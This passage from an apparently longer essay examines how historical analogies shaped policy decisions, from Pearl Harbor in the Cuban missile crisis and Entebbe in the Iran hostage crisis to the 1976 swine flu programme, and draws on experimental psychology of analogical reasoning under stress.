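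The group met again on 18 October. Dean Rusk argued that notifying Khrushchev first would make a strike more legitimate and keep the allies on side, but he did not mention Pearl Harbor. Kennedy objected that the Soviets might hide the missiles in the woods or threaten to take Berlin. Robert McNamara said that American reconnaissance could probably keep track of the missiles. Then Ball said that striking without warning "is like Pearl Harbor", conduct one might expect of the Soviet Union but not of the United States. From that point Kennedy argued for a warning. He answered his own objection about Berlin by saying Khrushchev would grab it anyway, and he proposed announcing the discovery on Friday and striking on Saturday. "It isn't Pearl Harbor in that sense", he said, because everyone would know. When General Maxwell Taylor suggested striking on a Sunday, the day of the Japanese attack, Kennedy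 remarked that Sunday had "historic disadvantages".

Rusk and Ball wanted the same thing for similar reasons, but Kennedy agreed only after Ball argued for it in terms of Pearl Harbor. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a transcript can get, though McNamara's reassurance came between their arguments and may have removed Kennedy's main practical objection.

The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, changed his mind more sharply. On the first day he favoured an invasion and wondered aloud about creating a pretext for one, to "sink the *Maine* again or something". The *Maine* was an American battleship whose destruction at Havana in 1898 helped to start a war with Spain. Two days later he said that Ball had "a hell of a good point", and on 19 October he spoke against a sneak attack, in a speech that the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, later said had converted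 him. Robert Kennedy may have been following his brother, whose opinion had shifted first, but he clearly had not opposed an attack from the start and then used Pearl Harbor to support that view.

Early accounts of the Cuban missile crisis gave the opposite impression, that Robert Kennedy never changed his mind. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter and counsel, wrote that at one of the first meetings Robert Kennedy passed him a note saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's prime minister in 1941, felt when planning Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, tells a version of the same story. But nobody has found the note, and Tierney suspects that Sorensen embellished his friend's early conversion when Robert Kennedy was beginning to think about running for president. Morgan (2023) notes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that accounts by the president's own circle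 dominated the early writing on the crisis. Without the tapes, historians would be testing the sceptics' claim against those accounts.

Tierney concludes that the Pearl Harbor analogy was sufficient to rule out a surprise strike, but finds it harder to show that it was necessary. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because Kennedy also had practical reasons, and nobody knows what he would have done if the air force had been able to promise to destroy every missile. On 22 October he said that a quick strike would have brought "all the difficulties of Pearl Harbor" without finishing the job. He also wanted to give Soviet personnel a chance to leave the sites.

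The evidence better supports Tierney's narrower claim that without the analogy the group would probably not have distinguished so sharply between striking with and without warning. The distinction mattered because it left the group with a worse form of air strike. Once Khrushchev had been warned, the Americans would have to expect alerted Cuban air defences and would need a much larger attack, which made Soviet retaliation more likely. The analogy therefore made the blockade look better by comparison, but it gave no one a reason to think the blockade would work.

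Kennedy's earlier conduct makes it hard to attribute the moral objection to settled principle. In 1961 he had backed a surprise attack on Cuba, the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and his administration was still running sabotage operations on the island. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, told him that the comparison with Pearl Harbor was "silly". Acheson later wrote that Japan had attacked without provocation thousands of miles from its shores, while the Soviets had installed missiles ninety miles from the American coast and denied it. Tierney largely agrees, and thinks the resemblance lay mostly in the image of aircraft arriving from the sea. The Bay of Pigs did not look like Pearl Harbor, so it had not troubled anyone in the same way.

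Not every analogy moved Kennedy. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told him that a blockade of Cuba would be like appeasement at Munich. The remark was wounding, because Kennedy's father had ruined his own political career by supporting appeasement, but Kennedy still chose the blockade.

The officials persuaded by the Pearl Harbor analogy also used it as a cover story. On the day of the announcement, Robert Kennedy suggested telling Congress that air strikes were "just not considered" because of Pearl Harbor, to avoid explaining the practical reasons against them. Rusk proposed "not done" instead, since they had considered the strikes for days. Anyone with only the public record would have seen this use of the analogy but missed its earlier effect on the discussion.

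Opponents of the Iraq war made the same comparison to Pearl Harbor in 2002 and 2003, among them Senator Edward Kennedy and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked for President Kennedy. It had little effect. Tierney's explanation is that the memory had faded and that an openly announced invasion looked nothing like the surprise attack of 1941. It may matter as much that neither man took part in the decision.

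### A crisis without a precedent

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and the new revolutionary government backed them. Governments had held diplomats before, but President Jimmy Carter's advisers could find no real equivalent, which is why David Patrick Houghton chose the case. According to Lynch's (2002) review of *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis*, Houghton asks how people reason about a problem that seems "almost entirely novel in character and therefore without precedent". Houghton (1996) argues in *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* that analogies may be crucial even then.

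Carter's team had several partial precedents. In May 1975 Cambodia seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*; American forces recaptured the ship and Cambodia released the crew. In July 1976 Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe, Uganda, and freed the passengers of a hijacked airliner. Both suggested a rescue. But after North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, in January 1968, Washington recovered the sailors, though not the ship, through negotiation alone. According to a review of Houghton's book in Middle East Quarterly, Carter acted on the rescue precedents because they were recent and came easily to mind. In April 1980 he sent a rescue mission, which he had to abandon in the Iranian desert. Eight American servicemen died when two aircraft collided.

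This is weaker evidence of influence than the missile crisis provides. Carter had tried diplomacy and economic pressure for more than five months before he used force, so he had in effect followed the *Pueblo* precedent first. His negotiations had failed and it was an election year, so he had reason enough to consider a rescue without Entebbe. The precedents may better explain why a rescue seemed feasible, though both were doubtful models. At Entebbe, commandos could land at the airport where the hostages were held, while the embassy was in the middle of a hostile city far from the sea. In the *Mayaguez* case, the Cambodians released the crew themselves.

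The students also had an analogy, the 1953 coup in which the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and restore the shah's power. When Carter admitted the exiled shah to the United States for medical treatment in October 1979, many Iranians expected a repeat. *Explaining the origins of the Iran hostage crisis* (2006) argues that the fear of "another 1953" was especially decisive for the hostage takers. If so, the students thought they were preventing a coup, while the precedents on Carter's side all concerned recovering captives.

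Hemmer compared the Iran crisis with the later Reagan policy that led to the Iran-Contra scandal and, according to Holsti's summary, concluded that analogies played a somewhat different role in each. That finding counts against any general claim about whether analogies change decisions, including the claim that they do.

### Two votes on war

Legislators argue in public and record their votes, so researchers can compare the analogies they use with the sides they take. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush and his supporters spoke of Munich, while opponents of a war spoke of Vietnam. In January 1991 the House of Representatives authorised force by 250 votes to 183 (Council on Foreign Relations, *TWE Remembers*), and the Senate followed by a narrow margin. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) tested whether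 the two analogies had shaped members' decisions. They found that members used analogies along party lines, and concluded that members used them only strategically.

The finding counts against Khong's argument but does not settle the matter. Members of the same party often share beliefs about the past as well as an interest in winning the vote, so a Republican could sincerely think of Munich because of the same beliefs that drew him to the party. Politicians are also most likely to use analogies as rhetoric in a debate before a vote. The study reveals little about how Bush himself had decided.

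Bush used the Munich analogy in private. Inboden (2013) quotes a letter of 31 December 1990 in which he asked his five children how many lives an earlier use of force against Hitler might have saved, and described the crisis as a clear case of good against evil. He had little reason to pretend to his children, so the letter is good evidence that he believed the comparison. But by then he had sent several hundred thousand troops to the Gulf, and he had declared in August that the invasion would not stand. The letter cannot show that Munich led him to that position, since he could have adopted the analogy after making up his mind and still sincerely believed it.

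In 2013 an analogy with the Iraq war worked against the British government in Parliament. After a chemical attack killed civilians in a suburb of Damascus on 21 August, the prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action against the Syrian government in principle. On 29 August the Commons refused by 285 votes to 272, the first time a prime minister had lost a vote on war and peace since 1782. *Precedents, Parliaments, and Foreign Policy* (Kaarbo and Kenealy, 2016) traces part of the defeat to memories of the 2003 Iraq war. Cameron conceded in his opening speech that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion and spent much of the speech explaining how Syria differed, but MPs kept returning to Iraq.

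MPs of all parties cited Iraq as a warning, whereas members of Congress in 1991 had divided by party. Kaarbo and Kenealy take this as a sign that the analogy was more than a partisan tactic, though they allow that people who opposed intervention anyway probably used it strategically. The pattern fits both readings, because Iraq would have been the most convenient argument for opponents of the motion in any party. The thirty Conservatives who voted against Cameron came disproportionately from a wing of the party that already disliked him, and the government whips had done little to win over waverers. Kaarbo and Kenealy therefore treat Iraq as one cause among several. It need not have been a large one, since the motion would have passed if seven MPs had changed sides.

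In the Syria debate, many speakers drew a lesson about procedure from Iraq. Tony Blair's government had made claims about Iraqi weapons that proved false, so these MPs now wanted fuller intelligence, clearer legal advice and more time. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary in 2003, said that the failure had raised the bar for military action. Most MPs did not conclude from Iraq that Britain should never attack Syria. Labour's rival motion, which the House also rejected, would have allowed force once United Nations inspectors had reported. Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, replied for the government that it would be a "double tragedy" if the memory of Iraq led Britain to abandon international law.

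Khong's six tasks all concern what to do. Kaarbo and Kenealy would add four about how to decide: suggesting a good process, judging its legitimacy, predicting whether it will lead to success, and warning of the dangers of a bad one. Lessons of this kind can outlast the crisis when legislators write them into rules. In the years before Congress passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits how long a president can keep troops in combat without its approval, senators repeatedly argued for more congressional control by saying they wanted no more Vietnams. In 2000, five years after Dutch peacekeepers failed to protect the Bosnian town of Srebrenica, the Dutch government accepted a parliamentary say over military missions. Britain has no such law. Strong (2023), in *Does Parliament decide on war?*, says that whether the Commons gets a say in future will depend on MPs' experience of earlier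 operations, as well as the prime minister's view, the balance between and within parties, and the type of operation.

### What an analogy does to public opinion

Researchers can randomly assign analogies to members of the public, though not to presidents. The Strategist's article on Munich cited an unnamed recent study that found appeals to history could swing opinion towards a policy "by about 7 percent". *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports a matching figure from three online survey experiments on 4,444 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's decision. Some also read a historical analogy that the president used to justify it.

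| Date and sample | Imaginary crisis | President's decision | Justification tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, 1,166 people | China invades Taiwan | A strong military response | Munich |
| | China builds a military base in Panama | A naval blockade | The Cuban missile crisis |
| May 2024, 1,809 people | Mass killing of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar | Military intervention | The Bosnian war |
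| | Nuclear crisis with Iran | A limited strike, not regime change | The Vietnam war or the Philippine–American war |
| June 2024, 1,469 people | China invades Taiwan | A strong military response | Munich, the president's "gut", or expert advice |

Across the three experiments, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The average rise on the five-point response scale was 0.2 points. The study measured confidence in the president's choice, which is not quite the same as support for the action, so The Strategist's wording is slightly off. Analogies improved opinions of the president himself more, by about 14 points on a measure of traits such as competence and knowledge of history. The result held for both Democrats and Republicans.

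The comparison group read that the president had made the same decision but not why. Real presidents always give reasons, so a fairer test compares an analogy with another reason, as Blair and colleagues did in the June 2024 experiment. The Munich analogy did better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling but no better than a recommendation from Defense and State Department experts. The gut-feeling and expert versions also included a warning that letting China have Taiwan would embolden it to take more land, so respondents got the lesson of Munich without the name. With 1,469 people in four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that a historical analogy persuades people better than a competent official making the same argument. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the journal version, describes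 analogies in its abstract as just one of many devices open to leaders.

The two analogies in the Iran scenario had no statistically significant effect. Both warned against regime change, which the president had already rejected, and neither gave a direct reason for the limited strike he had chosen. The missile crisis was nearly the reverse, because Pearl Harbor mattered there as an argument against something the group was about to do. Kennedy's advisers were choosing among options, but the survey respondents were judging a decision already made, so a warning about a rejected option was of little use to them.

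Analogies had less effect in an experiment that used a real leader's words. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky gave speeches to foreign audiences that drew on their own history. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) tested excerpts from these speeches on people in four countries. The excerpts referred to the Second World War for the British, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the Americans, and the Holocaust for the Germans and the Israelis. They stirred emotions in all four countries but increased support for aid only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little. The effect may have been weaker than in the American experiments because Zelensky was a foreigner asking for help, and because many of his listeners had already made up their minds about a war they had seen on the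 news.

Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies also found weak effects or none. In one, on police reform in Chile, a comparison with the Pinochet dictatorship persuaded only people who already leaned towards reform. So 7 points looks like the upper end of what a single analogy can do for a leader at the start of a crisis, when people know little about it and nobody is arguing back. The effect is probably smaller in an open debate, because opponents can answer a Munich analogy with a Vietnam one.

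No comparable number exists for leaders. Blair and colleagues suggest repeating their surveys on officials, and cite research in which elites respond to experiments much as the public does. But officials in a survey would still be judging someone else's decision, without the pressure of making it themselves. The case studies are consistent with a moderate effect. An analogy can put a group off an option it was about to take, as Pearl Harbor did in 1962, and it can tip a close vote, as Iraq may have done in 2013. None of these cases shows a leader getting his goal from an analogy. Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba before anyone mentioned Pearl Harbor, and Carter wanted the hostages home regardless of Entebbe.

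## Why do people under pressure choose poor analogies?

Kennedy's advisers thought of Pearl Harbor and Carter's thought of Entebbe, though neither event closely matched the crisis they faced. Psychologists explain such choices by dividing analogical reasoning into steps. *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) describes these steps. A person recalls a source case, works out which parts of it correspond to parts of the target case (mapping), uses those correspondences to draw a conclusion, and checks the conclusion against what is known about the target case. People recall source cases mainly by surface similarity, and pay more attention to structural similarity once they start mapping. A leader may therefore reason carefully from an event that came to mind because of a superficial resemblance to the crisis.

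A queue outside a bank that people expect to fail works more like a rush on petrol stations after rumours of a shortage than like the queue it resembles, outside a shop on the first day of a sale. At both the bank and the petrol station, people hurry for fear that others will get there first, and their hurry brings on the shortage. A bank manager who thought of the petrol rush would try to convince customers that there was enough for everyone, but a manager who thought of the sale would open more counters, and the bank would run out of money sooner.

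### Recalling a useful case

The best-known experiments on recall use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave some students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads let only small groups pass safely, so he divides his army and sends the groups along different roads to arrive together. The story has almost the same structure as the puzzle but a very different subject. In some of the experiments, the students got a hint that an earlier story might help.

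| What the students had read | Hint? | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% |
| The fortress story | Yes | 76% |
| A story about a general who divides his army for a parade | Yes | 49% |
| The fortress story and two unrelated stories, all memorised | Yes | 92% (11 of 12) |
| The fortress story and two unrelated stories, all memorised | No | 20% (3 of 15) |
| The fortress story alone, memorised | No | 41% (7 of 17) |

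The students without a hint remembered the fortress story as well as the others did, but 12 of the 15 who had memorised three stories said they had not thought to use any of the stories. Gick and Holyoak thought that perhaps only one of the 15 had noticed the likeness and used it. The groups were small, but later studies have found the same pattern. Pedone et al. (2001) give typical solution rates of about 10 per cent without a story and 30 per cent with one, and say that a hint adds roughly another 50 points. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the original experiment and also found that the hint helped. People do better within a single subject. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics or programming often use earlier examples as guides, but that this seldom happens unprompted when the two problems come from different fields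 and look different.

Students who read the fortress story also thought of fewer other options. They proposed an average of 1.2 solutions besides the converging rays, compared with 2.1 among students who read no story. The parade story helped many students even though its general had no enemy to defeat, so students could borrow a solution from a story whose problem didn't match theirs. In another experiment, 45 students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, ten went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. That treatment cannot work, because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including ones the students would reject, so some may have known it was a bad one.

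Some evidence on recall is more encouraging. Christensen and Schunn (2005) let people fail at a problem before they came across a useful clue, and many then used the clue without being told to. This order is closer to that of a crisis, where officials may face an unsolved problem for days. But in a similar, earlier test, Gick and Holyoak gave 20 students ten minutes on the tumour problem before they read the fortress story, and the early attempt made no difference.

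### Details that should not matter

If people recall events by their visible features, changing those features should change their advice. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested this with political science students. They read about an invented crisis in which a totalitarian state threatened a small democratic neighbour, and recommended an American response. One version contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as a briefing held in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fleeing in boxcars. In the other, the hall was named after Dean Rusk and the refugees fled in small boats, as many had from Vietnam.

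The name of a briefing room has no bearing on whether a country should go to war, yet the students who read the reminders of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response. Both groups gave similar ratings of how closely the crisis resembled each war. The students were probably unaware that they were using an analogy, so asking them to defend it would not have exposed its influence.

The students were responding to one invented crisis and had nothing to lose by recommending war. But Gilovich found a similar effect among sportswriters and football coaches who, despite their expertise, judged invented college players partly by irrelevant similarities to professional stars. Officials may have done the same in the Cuban missile crisis, if Tierney is right that an air strike on Cuba felt like Pearl Harbor mostly because of the image of aircraft coming in from the sea.

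### If Saddam is Hitler

Spellman and Holyoak studied how people use an analogy once they have it. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was analogous to Hitler, whether or not they agreed, and then to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush.

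In the analogy, Bush could be Churchill, who led the early opposition to Hitler, or Franklin Roosevelt, who was also an American president. Spellman and Holyoak concentrated on the 42 students who gave clear answers on the main parts. Of these, 34 (81 per cent) matched the leader and the country consistently, pairing Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with its wartime self, or Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. The choice also affected how students matched other countries. Those who had matched the United States with Britain mostly chose France as the counterpart for Saudi Arabia. Among those who had not, half of the students who found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia chose Britain.

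In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but different in emphasis. Students tended to match Bush with Churchill if their history emphasized Churchill, and with Roosevelt if it emphasized Roosevelt. Some histories were written to elicit a mixed answer, for instance by praising Churchill's leadership while stressing American supplies, but few students gave one. Of the 50 students with clear answers, 88 per cent again matched Bush and the United States with a leader and that leader's own country.

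People evidently work hard to make an analogy coherent, but a coherent analogy need not be a good one. These students neatly matched the parts of a comparison that some of them may have thought absurd. The coherence could still make the comparison more convincing, because every part seems to fit. The choice of roles also affects which policy the analogy suggests. Britain declared war after Germany invaded Poland, while the United States supplied arms and did not fight until it was attacked. Someone who accepts that Saddam is Hitler can therefore favor either going to war or only sending arms, depending on which part of the Second World War they read about most recently.

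Spellman and Holyoak wrote that it would not be "a great exaggeration" to say the United States went to war over an analogy. Their experiments cannot support that claim, because the researchers told the students which analogy to use, and Bush had committed himself to reversing the invasion of Kuwait months before.

### What stress and hurry do

Participants in these experiments were under little time pressure, so people choose poor analogies even when they are calm. In *The impact of anxiety on analogical reasoning*, Tohill and Holyoak (2000) asked whether anxiety makes people worse at analogical reasoning. They pointed out that people most need analogies in new, confusing and troublesome situations, which also make them anxious.

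In an earlier experiment, Leon and Revelle (1985), in *Effects of Anxiety on Analogical Reasoning*, gave 102 people 100 puzzles made of geometric shapes, under relaxed or stressful conditions. But the stressful condition included pressure to work fast, and people who hurry make more mistakes whether or not they are anxious. Tohill and Holyoak therefore made people anxious before the task and gave everyone the same time for it. Eleven students had to count backwards aloud from 1,000 in steps of 13 for 45 seconds, while one experimenter corrected their mistakes and another told them they were too slow. They also learned that they would have to do it again at the end. Eleven others counted forwards from one at their own pace.

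Both groups then looked at ten pairs of drawings, for 15 seconds each, and said which object in the second drawing went with a particular object in the first. In one pair of this kind, the first drawing shows a woman receiving groceries from a man, and the second shows another woman feeding a squirrel. The first woman looks like the second but has the same role as the squirrel, because both are being given food. The calm students matched objects by role 68 per cent of the time and the anxious students 45 per cent. In most of their other answers, the anxious students matched objects by appearance.

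The anxious students may have preferred the obvious match, so in a second experiment Tohill and Holyoak told 22 new students to match by role. The gap narrowed, but anxious students still matched by role less often, at 72 per cent against 84. Tohill and Holyoak attribute this to worry taking up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Matching by appearance requires attention to one object in each picture, while matching by role requires attention to several objects and the relations between them. Holyoak, Waltz and colleagues support this explanation in *Restricting Working-Memory Capacity Impairs Relational Mapping*, where they found that people also match less by role when something other than anxiety occupies their working memory.

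A later experiment found the opposite. In *How Does Anxiety Influence Analogical Mapping?*, Feldman, Hristova and Kokinov (2010) told 19 students in Bulgaria that at any moment they might have to give a five-minute speech on an unknown topic in front of a camera. These students chose the match based on relations 35 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for 19 others who expected no speech. The statistical test compared sets of pictures rather than people, so it is weak evidence of how other students would behave. The tasks also differed, since Tohill and Holyoak's students had 15 seconds to study each pair before they heard the question, while the Bulgarian students took about four seconds over the whole problem. Feldman and colleagues suggest that anxiety helps people notice simple relations faster but interferes with weighing one match against another. If so, it would do more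 harm in complicated cases than in simple ones, though nobody has tested this on anything resembling a political crisis.

Research on stress and intelligence tests is no more settled. *The Reassuring Absence of Acute Stress Effects on IQ Test Performance* found that acute stress did not lower people's results, although the researchers had expected it to.

The most relevant finding on how people choose a source case may come from an earlier study by Feldman and Kokinov, which asked people to think up their own analogies to a problem. Calm people drew on two or three different fields, some of them remote, while anxious people mostly stayed within one field close to the problem. The anxious group's analogies were individually no worse, but they were less varied. This agrees with May's complaint that policymakers search too little.

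Time limits have a clearer effect than anxiety. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people solved Raven's matrices, puzzles in which they had to work out which pattern completes a grid. Even a mild limit, which left nearly everyone enough time to finish, reduced accuracy and confidence. It also made people less likely to work out what the missing pattern should be before looking at the options. They hurried more than necessary, finishing on average with half their time left under the mild limit and a fifth under the strict one. The equivalent mistake in a crisis would be to settle on a precedent on the first day when the decision is not due for a week. Kennedy's group nearly made a similar mistake over the air strike in 1962, but had days of secret discussion to reconsider.

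### Why recent and personal events come first

Surface similarity does not explain why Carter's advisers thought of Entebbe rather than another rescue. *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a habit called availability, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is often sensible, because common events are usually easier to remember. But recency and direct experience also make events easier to recall, so someone who has watched a house burn will probably think fires more likely than someone who has read about one in the newspaper.

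Availability explains much of Jervis's list of the events that influence leaders most. A war that an official has lived through is vivid and often recent, and he or she has told the story many times. The official also remembers far more detail about it than about a war in a book, including names, places, weapons and arguments, so a new crisis has more to resemble. Repetition can also make an event easy to recall when nobody in the room experienced it, as it has with Munich.

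After the attacks of September 2001, their shared past led several senior members of the Bush administration to think of Vietnam, but they drew different lessons from it. Bush worried about public patience and Powell about strategy, while Mumford reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, pressed for relentless bombing because "bombing pauses smacked of Vietnam".

Officials have some reason to rely on recent events. The last war was fought with similar weapons, by some of the same governments, and under similar alliances, so it may well be a better guide than an older one. But major crises are rare. An official may know only two or three at first hand, and he cannot judge how typical one was by how easily he remembers it.

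### From students to officials

The strongest challenge to the laboratory results comes from the psychologists Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar, who asked people to invent analogies instead of waiting for them to notice one. Participants had to produce analogies supporting a position on cutting the Canadian government's deficit. Most of their analogies came from outside politics and economics and resembled the deficit in structure, not appearance. When other participants had to recall stories they had read, they relied mainly on surface features, as in the earlier experiments. Blanchette and Dunbar also collected analogies from newspaper coverage of Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, and found that politicians and journalists, too, drew mostly on remote subjects such as family life and sport.

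So people, including politicians, can find deep similarities when they look for them. But the politicians in Quebec were trying to persuade voters of their existing views, which is easier than diagnosing a situation they did not understand. They could also pick any comparison that made their point. A leader who compares a federation to a marriage can illustrate an argument, but cannot learn from the comparison what happened the last time a government sent troops.

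Some of the laboratory findings should apply less to officials than to students. A third of the students in Spellman and Holyoak's first experiment could not name a counterpart for the United States, Bush, or both, and national security staff would do better. Officials also work in groups, which can remember more cases than one person. A colleague can give the kind of hint that the experimenter gave in the laboratory, as Ball did in 1962. Other findings probably apply just as much to officials. Gilovich's coaches were swayed by irrelevant similarities despite their expertise. Working in a group may also help less when its members are of similar age and career, because they may all remember the same few wars.

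The most important difference between the laboratory and a government is that Gick and Holyoak knew which story contained the answer. Their hint worked so well partly because it was reliable. Kennedy got two hints from experienced men, Munich from LeMay and Pearl Harbor from Ball, and had to decide which, if either, was relevant.

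## What did Neustadt and May warn against, and what checks did they propose?

Ernest May criticised officials for seizing on the first analogy that came to mind, and then tried to teach them to use history better. At Harvard he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had advised Truman, Kennedy and Johnson, ran a course for mid-career officials called "The Uses of History". According to a review in The New York Review of Books, their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly used analogies to support decisions they already believed were right. In 1986 Neustadt and May published their cases and methods as *Thinking in Time*.

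Neustadt and May called the habits they criticized "usual practice". Active History's *Tell me the story* (2010) lists them: officials plunge towards action, depend on fuzzy analogies, neglect the issue's own past, fail to think twice about key presumptions, stereotype other parties and seldom see a choice as part of a longer sequence. Two of the book's cases are mainly about analogies. In 1950 Truman went to war in Korea with the 1930s in mind, and in 1976 President Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu because his officials feared another 1918. Both analogies had some merit, but officials used them to settle questions that the analogies could not answer.

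### Korea, 1950

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, Truman reversed his earlier policy and committed American ground troops within a week. He had chaired the meeting at which the National Security Council endorsed the military planners' low estimate of Korea's value and their advice against using American force there. He and the Joint Chiefs had also agreed to withdraw the roughly 50,000 American troops in Korea, at a time when their worries about Soviet aggression centred on Europe (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025).

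The invasion of South Korea reminded Truman of Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to prevent such attacks, had stopped none of them. Truman later wrote that communism was "acting in Korea just as Hitler, Mussolini, and the Japanese had acted". None of his advisers questioned whether the analogy applied.

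Neustadt and May nevertheless supported Truman's decision to fight. Military planners had asked what Korea was worth as territory, but had left out what other governments would conclude if an open invasion succeeded. The analogy with the 1930s drew Truman's attention to that question. He also had motives unrelated to the 1930s. His poll ratings were falling, Republicans accused him of having "lost" China to the communists, and he feared that Europeans would be disheartened if America did nothing. The analogy may therefore have been less decisive than his memoirs suggest.

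The analogy was much less useful for deciding when to end the war. In September 1950 American forces landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon, and the invaders soon retreated. By then Truman had stopped the aggressor and restored the border, as he thought the League should have done. But he let the army go on into the North to unite the country, which brought China into the war. Neustadt and May thought a written comparison with the 1930s might have dissuaded him, or at least shown him how far he was going beyond his original purpose. In their discussion of objectives they point out that if a situation was tolerable earlier, "one possible objective is to put it back the way it was".

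Their argument assumes that the lesson of the 1930s was to restore borders. But in the world war that followed, the Allies did not stop at the German border, and someone who saw North Korea's leader as a new Hitler could have concluded that Truman should go all the way. A list would have helped only if it had also included the differences that made going north dangerous, such as China's warnings and the atomic bomb that North Korea's patron, the Soviet Union, had tested in 1949. Truman would also have needed to revisit the list in September. In June the question had been whether to fight at all, but by September the army was winning and he had a chance to show the Republicans that Democrats could "roll back" communism.

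### Swine flu, 1976

Joseph Califano, who became secretary of health, education and welfare in January 1977, asked Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to reconstruct how the previous administration had decided on its swine flu vaccination programme. Their official study, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), draws on files and on interviews with most of those involved.

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the laboratory of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in him and three other men. Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases, and a sample of blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Richard Krause, who had just become director of the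 National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, recalls a figure of about 200 in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. Doctors looked for the virus among civilians nearby, in other army camps, in other states and abroad, but found no other case of one person infecting another.

Scientists believed that a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and half a million in the United States, many of them young adults. People under 50 probably had no specific antibodies to it. The virus also differed from the strains then circulating, and experts assumed that such a change would lead to a pandemic. But the swine virus had been mild when it last circulated among people in the 1920s, doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918, and no laboratory could yet test how deadly the new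 virus was.

Family stories made the 1918 pandemic more vivid to officials than the evidence did. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard "ghastly tales" of it from his father, a physician, and traded them with his deputy, who had heard similar ones from his own father. When the deputy described the threat at a departmental staff meeting on 15 March, the staff began telling stories of 1918. The health secretary, David Mathews, ordered copies of a new book on the pandemic and gave one to Ford.

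Officials used the 1918 analogy to define the threat and the stakes, but they could not take a remedy from it, since there had been no effective vaccine in 1918. They took the remedy, vaccination, from the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, when vaccine had reached Americans too late. Federal health officials had been holding workshops since 1971 on how to do better. Fort Dix seemed to be their chance, because they had found the virus there months before the next flu season.

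On 10 March the CDC's committee of outside vaccine advisers met and agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance that the virus would spread at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not share their estimates, and few expected the disease to be severe. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some may have had the same figure in mind for severity. If so, their estimates implied a chance of another 1918 of between one in 2,500 and one in 25. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March, although nobody had found new evidence since the meeting, Mathews told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that, according to projections, it would kill a million Americans.

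Mathews had asked how probable a pandemic was, and Cooper's deputy had answered "unknown". Mathews took this to mean the probability was greater than zero, and he thought no elected government could decline to act and later explain that the risk had been only 2 or 5 per cent.

Sencer's memorandum combined four decisions: to manufacture the vaccine, to plan its distribution, to inject everyone, and to watch for the disease. Only the first was urgent, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and needed an order within about two weeks. But Sencer presented the whole programme as "go or no go", with a goal of immunising 213 million people in three months. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, later asked "So why decide twice?" when explaining why the White House went along.

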